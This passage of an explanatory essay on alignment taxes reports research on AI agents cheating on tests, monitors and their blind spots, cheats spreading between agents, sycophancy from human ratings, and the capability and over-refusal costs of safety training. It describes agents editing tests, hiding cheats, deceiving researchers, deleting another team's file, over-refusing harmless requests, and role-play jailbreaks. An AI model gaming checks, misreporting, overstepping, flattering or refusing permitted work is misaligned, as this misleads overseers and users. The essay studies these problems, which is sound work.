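| Let agents read the tests but not edit them | Edits stop, other cheats continue | Recovers |
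| Allow several submissions, with feedback | Rises from 33% to 38% on average | Rises from 80% to 83% |
| Let agents stop and flag the task for a person | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Falls slightly |
| Replace the loosest prompt with the strictest, on short problems | GPT-5 falls from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% | No significant change |

Hiding the tests makes honest work harder, probably because an honest programmer also uses them to learn details that the written task leaves out. Making the tests read-only avoids that problem, but it mainly helps with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests.

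Feedback makes an agent both more useful and more likely to cheat, but it adds far more legitimate passes than cheats if faulty tests are rare. If one task in 20 has a faulty test, letting the agent submit several times yields about 2.9 more passes on tasks with sound tests and 0.25 more cheats per hundred tasks, or about 11 extra passes for each extra cheat. That ratio is probably too high, because Zhong and colleagues also found cheating among the passes on solvable tasks.

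The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a necessary link. An agent that can flag a task can finish without passing, and GPT-5 usually did this. The stricter prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems, with no measured drawback. But flagging helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less, and on the SWE-bench tasks a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%.

### Catching cheats and paying for results

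If prompts aren't enough, a developer can have another model read each attempt and withhold the reward when it finds a cheat. Zhong and colleagues tested two Claude models as monitors. They caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had kept an outdated behaviour that the task required it to remove, and justified this as backward compatibility.

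Even with a monitor that catches 65% of cheats, cheating may still earn more reward than honest work. In the postage example, shortcuts passed 95% of the time and honest attempts 30%. If caught cheats earn nothing, a shortcut still averages 0.95 × 0.35, or about 0.33, slightly more than the 0.30 for honest work. If a caught cheat loses a point, the shortcut's average falls to about −0.28, below that of honest work. But a cheat that the monitor misses still earns full reward, so this training can also teach the model to cheat less visibly. A monitor that wrongly flags good work also teaches the model to avoid legitimate methods.

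Asking a model what it did is not a reliable way to detect cheating. In tests by AISI, models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

Undetected cheating also inflates measures of usefulness. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports the security company Dreadnode's tests of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. When they weren't warned against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the answer from a file in the test system. The models solved 26.1% of the tasks without cheating.

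Suppose a developer trains one of these agents to stop cheating, and it still solves exactly the tasks it used to solve honestly. Its pass rate falls by 15 points, which looks like a large alignment tax, although the agent has lost no ability to do the work. Comparing only pass rates therefore exaggerates how much ability an agent loses when it is trained to be honest. This also matters commercially, because a developer that prevents cheating may fall behind on leaderboards whose operators don't check for it.

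The strictest prompt in the Dreadnode tests included a list of forbidden behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more with the warning than without it. The cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system, which a company might reasonably consider worse.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

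Special-casing a postage function does little harm by itself, but rewarding it may teach a model to cheat more generally. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a forum paper, argues that this happens. Its experiments used 8,993 model-generated tasks to study whether training on low-stakes cheating carries over to high-stakes tasks. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

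One remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions instead of the reward. The developer adds a line to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "make the tests pass by any means", and removes it when the model goes into use. The model is meant to learn to cheat only when asked. A study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites other work in which inoculation prompting prevented narrow training from causing broader misalignment, and reduced reward hacking when used during reinforcement learning. The remedy is attractive because the model can keep practising on the same tasks. But the study also found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and that it is hard to predict which prompt will work.

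Cheating can spread without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. The agents then received a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

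Marking the cheat as rejected gave little protection: 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. Agents share their work so that others can build on it, but sharing also spreads cheats. A team could delete cheats from the record instead of labelling them as rejected, but it would have to catch them first. Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Limiting which agents can read one another's work should therefore slow the spread, but it would also reduce collaboration.

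### Maths training and harmful requests

Training for better reasoning can also affect seemingly unrelated behaviour. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how often models comply with harmful requests, such as one for help with an illegal investment scheme. They first switched written reasoning off and on in four Qwen3 models without changing the models.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests, off → on | Maths accuracy, off → on |
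|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% → 22.9% | 8.3% → 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% → 15.7% | 15.0% → 43.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% → 23.1% | 11.7% → 42.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% → 14.1% | 41.7% → 42.1% |

Reasoning increased both skill and compliance in the first three models. Yan and colleagues observed that long reasoning often dealt mainly with how to carry out a request, such as writing a detailed tutorial, and left out whether to do it. But compliance also nearly doubled in the last model, whose maths score hardly changed, which suggests that the increase in compliance was not simply a result of better maths.

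They then trained eight open models on worked solutions to maths problems. On average, compliance rose by about one percentage point with each of the two easier sets of problems and by about five with the hardest. Compliance stayed almost unchanged when the models were trained on the same kind of questions but only had to copy earlier text. The increase therefore came from the reasoning, not from the wording of maths problems.

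The most useful experiment changed the style of the worked solutions. In one version, the reasoning took lazy shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess or relying on a familiar pattern. In the other, a model had rewritten the solutions to remove these shortcuts. The lazy version raised compliance in all eight models, by about 15 points on average. The cleaned version lowered it in five. Mixtral-8x7B's compliance rose by 29 points even with the cleaned version, while average compliance across the other seven models fell by about two points.

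So maths training doesn't have to make a model more compliant, at least for most of these models. The researchers trained the models on worked solutions instead of rewarding results, so this is indirect evidence about outcome-based training. It is still relevant because the lazy reasoning didn't lead to wrong answers. A test that checks only the final answer would therefore reward it as highly as careful reasoning, just as the postage tests rewarded the special cases.

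### Do the most capable models cheat most?

In ImpossibleBench, better models generally cheated more, as we would expect if cheating came from the same ability as good work. However, the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Tests of current models give different results from ImpossibleBench.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a benchmark of ordinary tasks that an agent can complete by cheating. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish the job. In an example from Faisal, an agent had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

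| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in overall capability and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Both are near the top of this table, so a model can be among the most capable and still rarely cheat on tasks like these. Their order in the table is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same score as Fable, and its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a few runs could change the ranking. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

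Other results also don't show cheating rising with capability. AISI found no clear trend in its cybersecurity tests, and attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists cheating rates from those tests, with 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on long tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and at least one model never took them.

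How often a model cheats can depend as much on the tasks as on the model. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a set of programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% on Gray Swan's scenarios therefore doesn't mean that it will cheat in 0.8% of a company's own tasks.

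Comparing different models shows that high capability doesn't require frequent cheating. As with hallucination rates, though, the comparison doesn't show what each developer gave up to make its model more honest, so the last few points of capability may still come at the expense of honesty, or vice versa.

OpenAI's own figures show much less overstepping in its newer model. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model was also more useful. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Greater persistence and skill evidently don't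 have to bring more overstepping, at least in the kind of situation OpenAI designed the test for.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

The improvement didn't carry over reliably to the next model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially in doing tasks without human help. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company said the model "didn't quite meet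 the bar" for safety.

The case fits the idea that training for independent work also produces overstepping, since the expected gain and the reported failures both concerned what the model did without supervision. But one cancelled model can't show that the gain and the failures were inseparable. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks from Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table.

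The main loss was therefore time. Customers kept using GPT-6 Astra and waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra. Some of the improvement they missed would have been lost anyway, because customers have to check the work of an agent that deceives people, which uses up some of the time it saves. OpenAI also paid for a model it couldn't sell. Tests that compare finished models don't measure this kind of alignment tax, and it may recur. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

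## Why users reward agreement and flattery

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing, before any customer used it, but the company's tests had missed another kind of misalignment in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, did well in testing and pleased early users, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising users more than the facts support. Many users enjoy it, unlike failures such as a deleted file or a faked test result. A safeguard against sycophancy can therefore make a model's answers more accurate but lower the ratings developers use to judge it.

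### How approval enters training

Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant produce answers the reward model scores highly. Some also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their products. Before a release, OpenAI tries a new version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use it. Picking versions this way favours whatever users approve of, even if none of the trial data is used in training.

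Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when raters lean towards agreement. In a simplified case, a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects it in a share w of comparisons. Training then changes the odds that the model agrees:

new odds = old odds × (w/(1 − w))ᵏ

Here k increases with how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose the model initially agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time and raters prefer agreement 60% of the time. After training, the model agrees 27% of the time if k is 1 and about 65% if k is 5. If raters instead preferred the correction 60% of the time, a k of 5 would cut agreement to about 3%. The same training can therefore teach a model to be accurate or to flatter, depending on what raters prefer, and can turn their slight preference into a strong habit in the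 model.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake or answers that correct it. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers of each kind. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled more answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

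Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes are a bigger problem when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with thumbs-up buttons.

Sycophancy has other sources besides approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release. It measured the lead a model's own answer has over the one a user suggests, as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, the lead is 2.1. A suggestion that changes these to 40% and 50% reduces the lead by 2.3, enough to change the model's answer. The same reduction wouldn't change the answer of a model that started at 98% and 1%,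 where the lead is 4.6. Counting changed answers therefore doesn't separate how much a model defers from how sure it was at the start.

By this measure, pretrained models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But they seldom dropped an answer when the user only expressed doubt. Every post-trained version did so more often, including versions trained only on example answers and not yet on preferences. When the user objected and suggested another answer, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers about as readily as low-confidence ones, so they seem to have been complying rather than reconsidering.

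### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it chose to rely on the test and trial results over the testers' impressions.

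The GPT‑4o update reached all users on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since said that it will block a release over such problems even when user trials look good.

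The case is good evidence that early approval can mislead a developer. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its diagnosis an early assessment.

### What agreeable advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

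They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four dilemmas from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The first also varied whether the tone was warm or neutral, and the second varied whether participants were told the reply came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the groups that received sycophantic replies scored on scales from 1 to 7.

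| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, source varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

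Yet people preferred the sycophantic replies, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they also reported 6% to 9% more trust in the model and were 13% more willing to use it again. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The experiments have no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The imagined dilemmas avoid this problem because forum users had already judged those cases. The experiments also measured willingness to return only by asking participants after one session.

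Replies that endorsed bad behaviour harmed participants' judgement about as much in a neutral tone as in a warm one, with no significant difference between the two. This suggests friendliness alone isn't the problem, provided a model can be friendly without changing what it tells people.

### Does training for warmth cause errors?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models on the result: GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

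After models were trained to be warmer, their error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical questions. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase in the main analysis was 7.4. The average grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for the smallest model's knowledge score, so a developer relying on those tests could miss the problem.

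Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the model and the type of question. This suggests that warmth caused the extra errors in the warm models, though the cold answers may have differed from the warm ones in other ways.

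Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disputed this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original answers and once with warm versions. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the tests both papers used.

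| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| General knowledge | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical questions | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on warm answers reduced accuracy no more on average than training on the original ones, so in these models most of the loss seems to come from retraining on old chat data. This doesn't refute the *Nature* result, whose cold-style control covered three larger models that lost little accuracy when trained on cold answers. The newer experiment also used about ten times as many conversations. Small models may lose accuracy from this kind of training whatever its tone.

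In a second experiment, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, all with warm answers. After training on it, the models' accuracy on the same three tests stayed within three points of the original models. But on 125 questions that measure whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. The warm models retained their knowledge but contradicted it more often when pressed, which is closer to sycophancy than to ignorance.

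### Value as rated and value as it serves the user

An answer's usefulness can mean its perceived value, which is how highly users rate it, or its actual value, which is how well it serves them. The two are likely to match when users can easily check the result, for example by running a program. They can differ when someone asks whether a rash is harmless or who should apologise after a quarrel.

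Reducing sycophancy can lower perceived value. Suppose a reward model scores agreement above correction on 35 of 100 prompts containing a mistake, which is within the range Shapira and colleagues found. A model that corrects all 100 mistakes will receive a lower average reward than one that agrees with the user on those 35 and corrects the rest. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, users also gave lower quality ratings to replies that matched the forum's judgement, so a developer who trained a model to give such replies would improve its advice but lower its ratings.

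But the argument that safety reduces usefulness only holds if flattery has actual value for users, beyond earning high ratings. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics to everyone who asks may get better reviews, but refusing them to patients with a cold doesn't make the doctor less useful. On factual questions and much personal advice, sycophancy makes a model worse at its job, so removing it improves both safety and usefulness. The ratings support the commercial claim that a company that removes flattery may lose customers to one that keeps it. There is a similar fear that users would abandon a chatbot that often says "I don't know".

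Comfort is an exception, because feeling understood is a real benefit. Someone who has just lost a parent may need sympathy more than a correction about the funeral arrangements, and would be worse off if removing sycophancy also made the model cold. How much usefulness would be lost depends on whether developers can remove false agreement and keep the warmth.

### Whether flattery keeps users

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable" (Dataconomy, 2025). Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o and made GPT-5 warmer. In a comparison by Surge AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, evaluators preferred GPT-4o 48% of the time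 and GPT-5 43%, with the rest tied.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and users protested again. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people.

These protests were about the version of GPT-4o that remained after the rollback, not the April update. Users said they valued its warmth, conversational style and help with creative ideas. The protests show that some people become strongly attached to a model's manner, but not that those people wanted it to tell them falsehoods. The 0.1% figure is also hard to interpret, since most people may have moved to newer models because those were the default or did other things better.

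Some people argue that sycophancy is bad for business because users notice it and stop trusting the product. OpenAI wrote in its account of the rollback that sycophantic interactions can be unsettling and cause distress. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which systems that rarely challenge mistakes feel less trustworthy. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite after a single conversation. Both results could be right if people enjoy agreement at first and lose trust once it has misled them, but testing this would require a study that follows users for months.

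There is better evidence that warmth and agreement can be separated. In the experiment that varied tone, Cheng and colleagues used warm replies that still told participants they were in the wrong. When sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies were both warm, the sycophantic ones lost most of their advantage in moral trust, which is belief in the adviser's integrity. OpenAI now lets ChatGPT users choose a friendlier style and adjust its warmth, which could give people the manner they liked in GPT-4o without the flattery. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing a model to be warm can also increase errors, though less consistently than training it to be warm.

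Training models to be warm without being sycophantic has so far had modest results. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained three small models to match their tone to the task, with firm answers for mistaken users, direct ones for mathematics and warm ones for emotional support. On questions that test whether a model sides with the user's stated view, the share of independent answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 6.4% to 7.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 4.3% to 5.6% in a DeepSeek model. All three still sided with the user more than 90% of the time. Scores for empathy in counselling fell in Qwen and rose slightly in the other two. These models were released before 2026, and larger, leading products may behave differently.

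A low sycophancy score can also be misleading. In one experiment from *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model reached a sycophancy rate of zero, but its accuracy fell from 76% to 51%, about what it would get by giving the same answer to every question. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the problem that a model that never changes its answer will also ignore users who are right. If a user objects to 100 answers and is right about 40, a model that always gives in will abandon 60 correct answers, and one that never gives in will keep 40 wrong ones. Tests that include only mistaken objections would give the model that never gives in a perfect score.

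## What refusals and safety training cost

A model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test that contains only dangerous requests, so developers also have to measure what a model can still do after they train it to refuse. Safety training may damage the model's ability to solve problems, or it may leave that ability intact but make the model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. A mathematics exam will detect lost ability but usually not over-refusal.

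### From tax to bonus

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made some of the early measurements in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They began by putting a 4,600-word prompt in front of each question instead of retraining their models. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, it lowered the scores of smaller models but raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On a test of predicting a missing word, it lowered scores slightly at every size. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

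Four months later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern with actual training. The small models suffered severe alignment taxes. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on general language tests when they saw only the question, and did as well as before training when the prompt included worked examples. Bai and colleagues called the improvement an alignment bonus, and warned that research on small models alone could be misleading about large ones.

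The bonus doesn't show that a model can learn to refuse without becoming less useful. The comparison was with pretrained models that had never learned to act as assistants, and the training taught helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so some of the gain probably came from learning to follow instructions. Bai and colleagues also found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained mainly to recognise helpful answers did much worse than chance at recognising harmless ones, and the reverse was also true. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, especially in larger models.

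Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as a subtraction:

tax = C(before) − C(after)

Here C is the model's score on a chosen set of general tests, measured before and after safety training. A negative tax is a bonus, meaning the score rose after training. The tax depends on the tests and on the starting model. An assistant that already follows instructions well has less room to improve with further training than a raw pretrained model, and its score can fall further.

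### Safety training and reasoning

The largest measured losses in capability from safety training are in models already trained to reason at length. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) further trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. One set of examples had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, from the SafeChain dataset, contained long reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

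| Version | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model on short refusals made it very safe but lowered its reasoning score by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Training it on SafeChain lowered the score by seven points but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

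Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes "inevitably" in its definition of the safety tax. But one result in *Safety Tax* is evidence against such a trade-off. On a second model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since the model became no safer, at least some of the lost accuracy came from the retraining itself. The short refusals may also have taught the models to reason briefly on all questions, not just harmful ones.

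### Training that loses less

If retraining makes a model less capable, the choice of examples should affect how much ability it loses. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models lose ability when they imitate text unlike their own. Safety examples usually come from another model or from people. The researchers had the model they were training rewrite each example in its own words, discarded failed rewrites, and trained it on the rest.

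They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in *Safety Tax*. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on the original short refusals, but only to 48.7% after training on the rewritten ones. The share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original examples and to 96.3% with the rewritten ones. Rewriting therefore reduced the accuracy loss from 39 points to nine, while the share of safe responses was about three points lower. The benefit varied a good deal across datasets. With two other sets of safety examples, the accuracy loss fell from 37 points to 16 and from 17 to 14.

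Another approach keeps the examples and changes how the model learns from them. Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. For each batch of examples, the software calculates a gradient, the direction that would increase the model's errors fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. A step that improves safety may also happen to move the parameters in a direction that damages something else. Sun, Zhang and colleagues remove that part of each step:

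1. Collect about 200 examples for each ability worth protecting. They used helpfulness and truthfulness.
2. Calculate the gradient for each ability, and convert the two gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, u₁ and u₂.
3. Calculate the safety gradient, g, from a batch of safety examples.
4. Subtract the parts of g that lie along the protected directions, leaving g − ⟨g, u₁⟩u₁ − ⟨g, u₂⟩u₂. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which measures how far g points along each direction.
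5. Move the parameters against what remains, and recalculate the protected directions every few steps.

Suppose a model had only two parameters and one protected direction, (0.6, 0.8), and the safety gradient was (2, 1). Their inner product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice the protected direction from the gradient leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the protected direction. A small step in a perpendicular direction hardly changes the protected ability, just as walking along the contour of a hill hardly changes your height. The subtraction removes most of the safety step in this example, but a real model has billions of parameters, so many other directions remain.

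The next table compares two models before safety training, after standard training in two stages, and after the same training with protected directions. The figures are averages of the paper's four safety tests and six general tests.

| Model | Training | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With protected directions | 87.8 | 55.0 |
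| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With protected directions | 80.0 | 47.9 |

The tax fell from 5.1 to 1.9 points for Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 for Llama, with almost no change in average safety. The improvement was largest in following detailed instructions, where Llama's score fell from 67.3% to 43.3% with standard training but only to 57.7% with the new method. But Qwen's score on a broad test of knowledge fell slightly further with protected directions than without them. The method protects what the chosen examples represent, and its mathematics holds only for small steps. Training also takes longer, with one stage increasing from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

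### An intact model that refuses too much

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined a similar projection with reinforcement learning. Another model grades each response to a harmful request on whether the reasoning assesses the danger, the reasoning and answer agree, both are free of harmful content, and the answer offers useful, safe advice. The training also includes ordinary mathematics and programming problems.

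By the usual measure, this eliminated the tax. On three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, average scores for mathematics, programming and knowledge changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points. Average safety scores rose by 28 to 52 points.

Over-refusal got worse, though. On three sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% on average, and after safety training it refused 47.7%. When Sun, Liu and colleagues added harmless requests to the training and rewarded the model for answering them, the rate fell to 22.3%, and safety fell by about three points. The model could still do mathematics as well as before. A SafeChain version refused only 2.0% of the harmless requests, but its safety score was 59.3%, compared with 96.1% for the new method.

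### Why refusal is imprecise

It is often unclear from a request what the answer is for. One example in *Safety Tax* is the question of what "the f word" is in Spanish. Huang and colleagues treat it as malicious and count an answer as a violation, but a translator or a parent might also ask it.

Biology has more serious cases. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both examples to explain why beneficial and harmful work can look alike. It adds that attackers know how to disguise their requests as ordinary research.

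Refusing only dangerous requests is harder when they are rare. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 comes from someone planning an attack, and a filter catches 99% of such requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it will flag about one dangerous request and 100 harmless ones. A filter also can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker if both send the same words and it has no other information. The same limit applies to an agent reading a refund email it can't verify.

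A related difficulty is that users want a model that can play a role or accept an imagined situation, and jailbreaks exploit this flexibility. A manager may want to rehearse a difficult conversation with an employee, and a novelist needs a villain who doesn't talk like a customer-service assistant. In each case the model has to set aside its usual manner and respond as the role or situation requires. The same flexibility can lead it to set aside its rules. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, found that role-play was one of the main ways to get current models to behave unsafely.

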